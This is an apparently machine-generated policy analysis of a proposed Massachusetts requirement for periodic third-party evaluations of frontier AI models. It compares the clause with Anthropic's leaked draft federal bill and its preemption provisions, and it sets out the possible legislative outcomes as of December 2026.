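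The outcome of a free speech argument is harder to predict. The Senate text would make a company publish its own opinion of how dangerous its products are, and a court might see that as compelled speech. The objection is weaker against the evaluation, because an outsider writes it and the company only has to link to it.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Senators from both parties were negotiating the one most likely to advance that year but disagreed over how far it should go, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Later in September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), from News From The States, reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

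By early December, Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days before the Massachusetts term does, and its unfinished bills will expire too. Someone could still attach preemption to a bill that has to pass in December, as House leaders tried to do in 2025.

The next Congress may threaten the Massachusetts clause in a different way. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The bills would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Developers might accept federal testing more readily if Congress overrode state testing rules in exchange. A strong federal testing law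 could therefore end the Massachusetts requirement more easily than a moratorium alone, though the public would lose less.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill on frontier AI that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

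Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. As in Massachusetts, the developer could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to petition a federal court and prove its case there, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, as Stanciuc explained.

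| | Massachusetts Senate text | Anthropic's draft federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| How often | At least every 120 days | Periodically |
| Who may evaluate | The attorney general must write standards | Registered evaluators, who could certify themselves |
| Who pays | Usually the developer | The developer may pay |
| Urgent findings | No 72-hour rule | Report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
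| Blocking a model | No power to do so | A federal court could do so at the department's request |

The draft would have given the federal government a power that Massachusetts would lack. But its definition of danger was narrower than the Senate text's in one way, because a risk had to be imminent before a court could act. If an evaluator found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, but knew of no one planning to use it that way, Massachusetts would require the evaluator to publish the finding. Under the federal draft, the Commerce Department might have struggled to show a court that the harm was imminent.

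### Would the draft have overridden the Massachusetts clause?

The draft would almost certainly have overridden the requirement for third-party evaluations every 120 days. According to Stanciuc, it would have preempted state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting.

The draft would probably have overridden most of the rest of chapter 93M as well. Frameworks, transparency reports and risk reports are public disclosures, the yearly audit is a kind of third-party check, and critical safety incidents have their own reporting rules. The protections for employees who raise concerns might have survived, since they belong to none of the three subjects. The effect on the confidential summaries that companies would send the attorney general is less clear, because they are disclosures but not public ones. The draft would also have endangered the Illinois audit law, which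 Anthropic had supported.

Brian Peters was in Boston on 29 September, 17 days before the leak, defending Anthropic's endorsement of the Massachusetts rules. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticized the company for offering Congress such a text as late as September. If his dating is right, Anthropic supported a state evaluation rule in the same month that it proposed that Congress displace such rules.

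The two positions can be reconciled in principle, because a company can support a state rule as a stopgap and still want a national rule to replace it later. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). But the positions are consistent only if the national rule is at least as strong as the state rule it replaces, and Anthropic's critics thought the draft was too weak.

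Critics mainly compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, found the draft weaker because it set no standards or licenses for evaluators and made it much harder to block a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups supporting the Massachusetts clause, said the draft made him "viscerally angry."

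Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. His warning also applies to Massachusetts, because the Senate text does not require licenses either, so a developer could choose an evaluator for being cheap and undemanding. It applies less strongly there because the evaluator would have to publish a report that others could criticize.

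### What Anthropic said afterwards

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's first public defense in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June proposals as a bill. He said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few of them, and that it did not include everything the company eventually wanted in law. Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill are normally understood to be asking for what it contains. That seems right, particularly for preemption, because the draft being unfinished could explain missing provisions but not the inclusion of a clause overriding state laws.

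By 20 October Anthropic had told lawmakers that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described Anthropic as a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published new proposals in late November. He asked for risk assessments inside companies, mandatory testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. He also wanted a waiting period to slow the cycle in which AI helps build more capable AI, and a way to hold back development on safety grounds. The response outside Anthropic was unenthusiastic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

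Amodei returned to the leaked draft in a long post on X on 6 December, answering a critic of the company's record. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, carried a full translation. Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. The first was that Anthropic had presented the language in a form that looked complete, so a leak would make it look like a finished bill. The second concerned the states. He wrote, in a translation back from the Chinese, that "the text was too broad on federal preemption."

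He added that he had not read the draft, because Anthropic did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a bill. By contrast, he said he had spent many hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047, the California bill of 2024. This may well explain how the wording got through, but it is less reassuring as a defense, since the congressional offices that received the draft had no obvious way of knowing how lightly Anthropic's chief executive took it.

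Amodei wrote that federal law should serve mainly as a floor for the states rather than a ceiling, which would leave room for the Massachusetts clause. He also said the passage of SB 53 had allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana. By his account, the company helped promote the Massachusetts rules rather than only endorsing them after senators had written them.

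The promise of a revision had become vaguer by then. Amodei said he was not sure whether Anthropic would draft new legislative language, and suggested that an informal framework for members of Congress to draw on might work better. Anthropic would support state and federal bills, or propose amendments, depending on how well they matched his November ideas. Until a new text appears, no one can check whether the company would protect a state law like the Massachusetts one.

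Amodei also defended making the government go to court. He argued that an agency with unlimited power over releases may never have to develop a disciplined process and so may approve models too easily, while one that must justify itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This is a reasonable point about how agencies behave over the years, but it is weaker in an emergency, when a model may already be in use while the lawyers prepare their case.

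OpenAI's position on mandatory outside assessments changed little over the same months. It already favored requiring them under federal law, and its November agreements with four assessors were voluntary. The company does not appear to have withdrawn its August request that Massachusetts copy Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree over Massachusetts, largely about who should require the evaluations and how often they should take place.

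### The talks in early December

The six Massachusetts negotiators received the economic development bill on 30 July and had not produced a compromise by 3 December, 18 weeks later. Mendelsohn reports that two of them, Representative Michlewitz and Senator Rodrigues, spoke that day about the legislature's unfinished work. Michlewitz said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while Rodrigues was optimistic. In Mendelsohn's account, neither remark was about the AI provisions.

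House majority leader Michael Moran had also lowered expectations before Michlewitz did, saying in mid-November that he did not believe the legislature would finish the 13 bills then outstanding by January, according to Lisinski. A week earlier, Senate President Karen Spilka had complained of "prolonged inaction," Lisinski reported in *Frustrated by ‘prolonged inaction,’ Spilka might backtrack on extending legislative deadline* (2026). Neither chamber held a roll call in the week of Thanksgiving, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026).

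The term ends on 5 January 2027, 33 days after the two chairmen's remarks. That is a short time, but enough if the negotiators agree, because each chamber can only accept or reject their report. The state's last two economic development bills, in 2022 and 2024, also missed the end of July, and each became law in November of the same year. This year's bill is already later than either, but the earlier bills suggest that a long silence from the negotiators doesn't mean they will fail to finish.

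The 2022 bill also gives supporters of the evaluation clause some reason to worry. Both chambers had approved tax relief that year, but the negotiators left it out after an old law on returning excess tax revenue disrupted the state's budget plans. Only one chamber has passed the evaluation clause, so negotiators could easily drop it too. The same tax law is in dispute again in 2026 because the Senate's bill includes a change to it that the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) called controversial. An argument over tax rebates could hold up the AI rules even if all six negotiators liked them.

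### The possible outcomes

#### The clause survives

If the negotiators keep the evaluation clause and Governor Healey signs it, the first evaluations will be due in October 2027, on the most workable reading of the start dates. The public would then get outside opinions, roughly every four months, on how dangerous each company's models are.

How reliably this happened would depend on whether the negotiators repaired the penalty clause. Anthropic would probably comply anyway, since it already works with evaluators and has endorsed the rule. The penalty matters more for a developer that dislikes the rule or expects a bad report, so supporters should probably care more about repairing the clause than about whether the interval is 120 or 180 days.

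#### Only a yearly audit survives

This is the outcome OpenAI has asked for, and it would give the House a compromise that Illinois has already enacted. One auditor could do most of the work for both states, so the additional cost would be small. The first audits in Massachusetts might take place a few months before those in Illinois, where the duty starts in 2028.

An audit would miss problems like Larkfield's flawed virology exam. The Senate text also excludes the risk report from the audit, so if the negotiators cut the evaluation and left the audit clause as written, nobody outside the company would have the job of checking the most important document it published. The negotiators might not intend this gap, and they could close it by having the auditor read the risk report too, although an ordinary auditing firm might not be able to judge it.

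#### The bill passes without outside checks

The negotiators could restore the Senate committee's disclosure rules or remove frontier AI from the bill. The practical difference would be modest, because California already requires large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and anyone in Massachusetts can read them. A Massachusetts disclosure law would mainly let the state's attorney general enforce the rules and give her reports of incidents and internal use.

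Evaluations would continue only where companies wanted them, as Anthropic and OpenAI currently do.

#### The whole bill dies

If the bill collapses over taxes, the immediate effect on AI developers would be the same as if the negotiators had removed the whole chapter, but the state would also lose the AI grants, the housing changes and the borrowing. Supporters of independent evaluations could still tell the next legislature that nobody rejected their proposal. They could not say that if the bill passed without the clause, because House negotiators would have declined a chance to accept it.

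They would have to refile the bill in the term that begins on 6 January. A new bill could correct the start dates and the penalty clause from the outset, but it might have less time than this one had. Spilka has suggested she may abandon the later deadline for conference bills, and the old rule would require formal votes by the end of July 2028. Congress might have passed its own testing law by then.

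#### Governor Healey vetoes the clause

Healey wants most of this bill, which began as her own, so she seems unlikely to veto all of it. She could veto only the AI chapter, or send it back with an amendment that reduces the evaluation to a yearly audit. She could explain either choice by pointing to her calls for federal regulation.

Whether legislators could override a veto would then depend on when the bill reached the governor. If they sent it on 15 December, her ten days would end on 25 December, leaving them 11 days to override. If it reached her after 26 December, she could wait until the term was over, and a veto of the AI chapter would be final. Supporters of the clause therefore need an agreement about ten days earlier than supporters of the housing provisions do, unless they are confident that she will sign it.

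Amodei wrote that California's SB 1047 was almost certain to be vetoed unless at least one large AI company was willing to be neutral, and that Anthropic was not yet large enough to count. He called Governor Newsom to restate the company's cautious support, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Healey would be deciding with Anthropic, now one of the largest developers, firmly in favor. OpenAI and Google would be opposed, and the state's technology industry has asked the legislature not to make Massachusetts an outlier.
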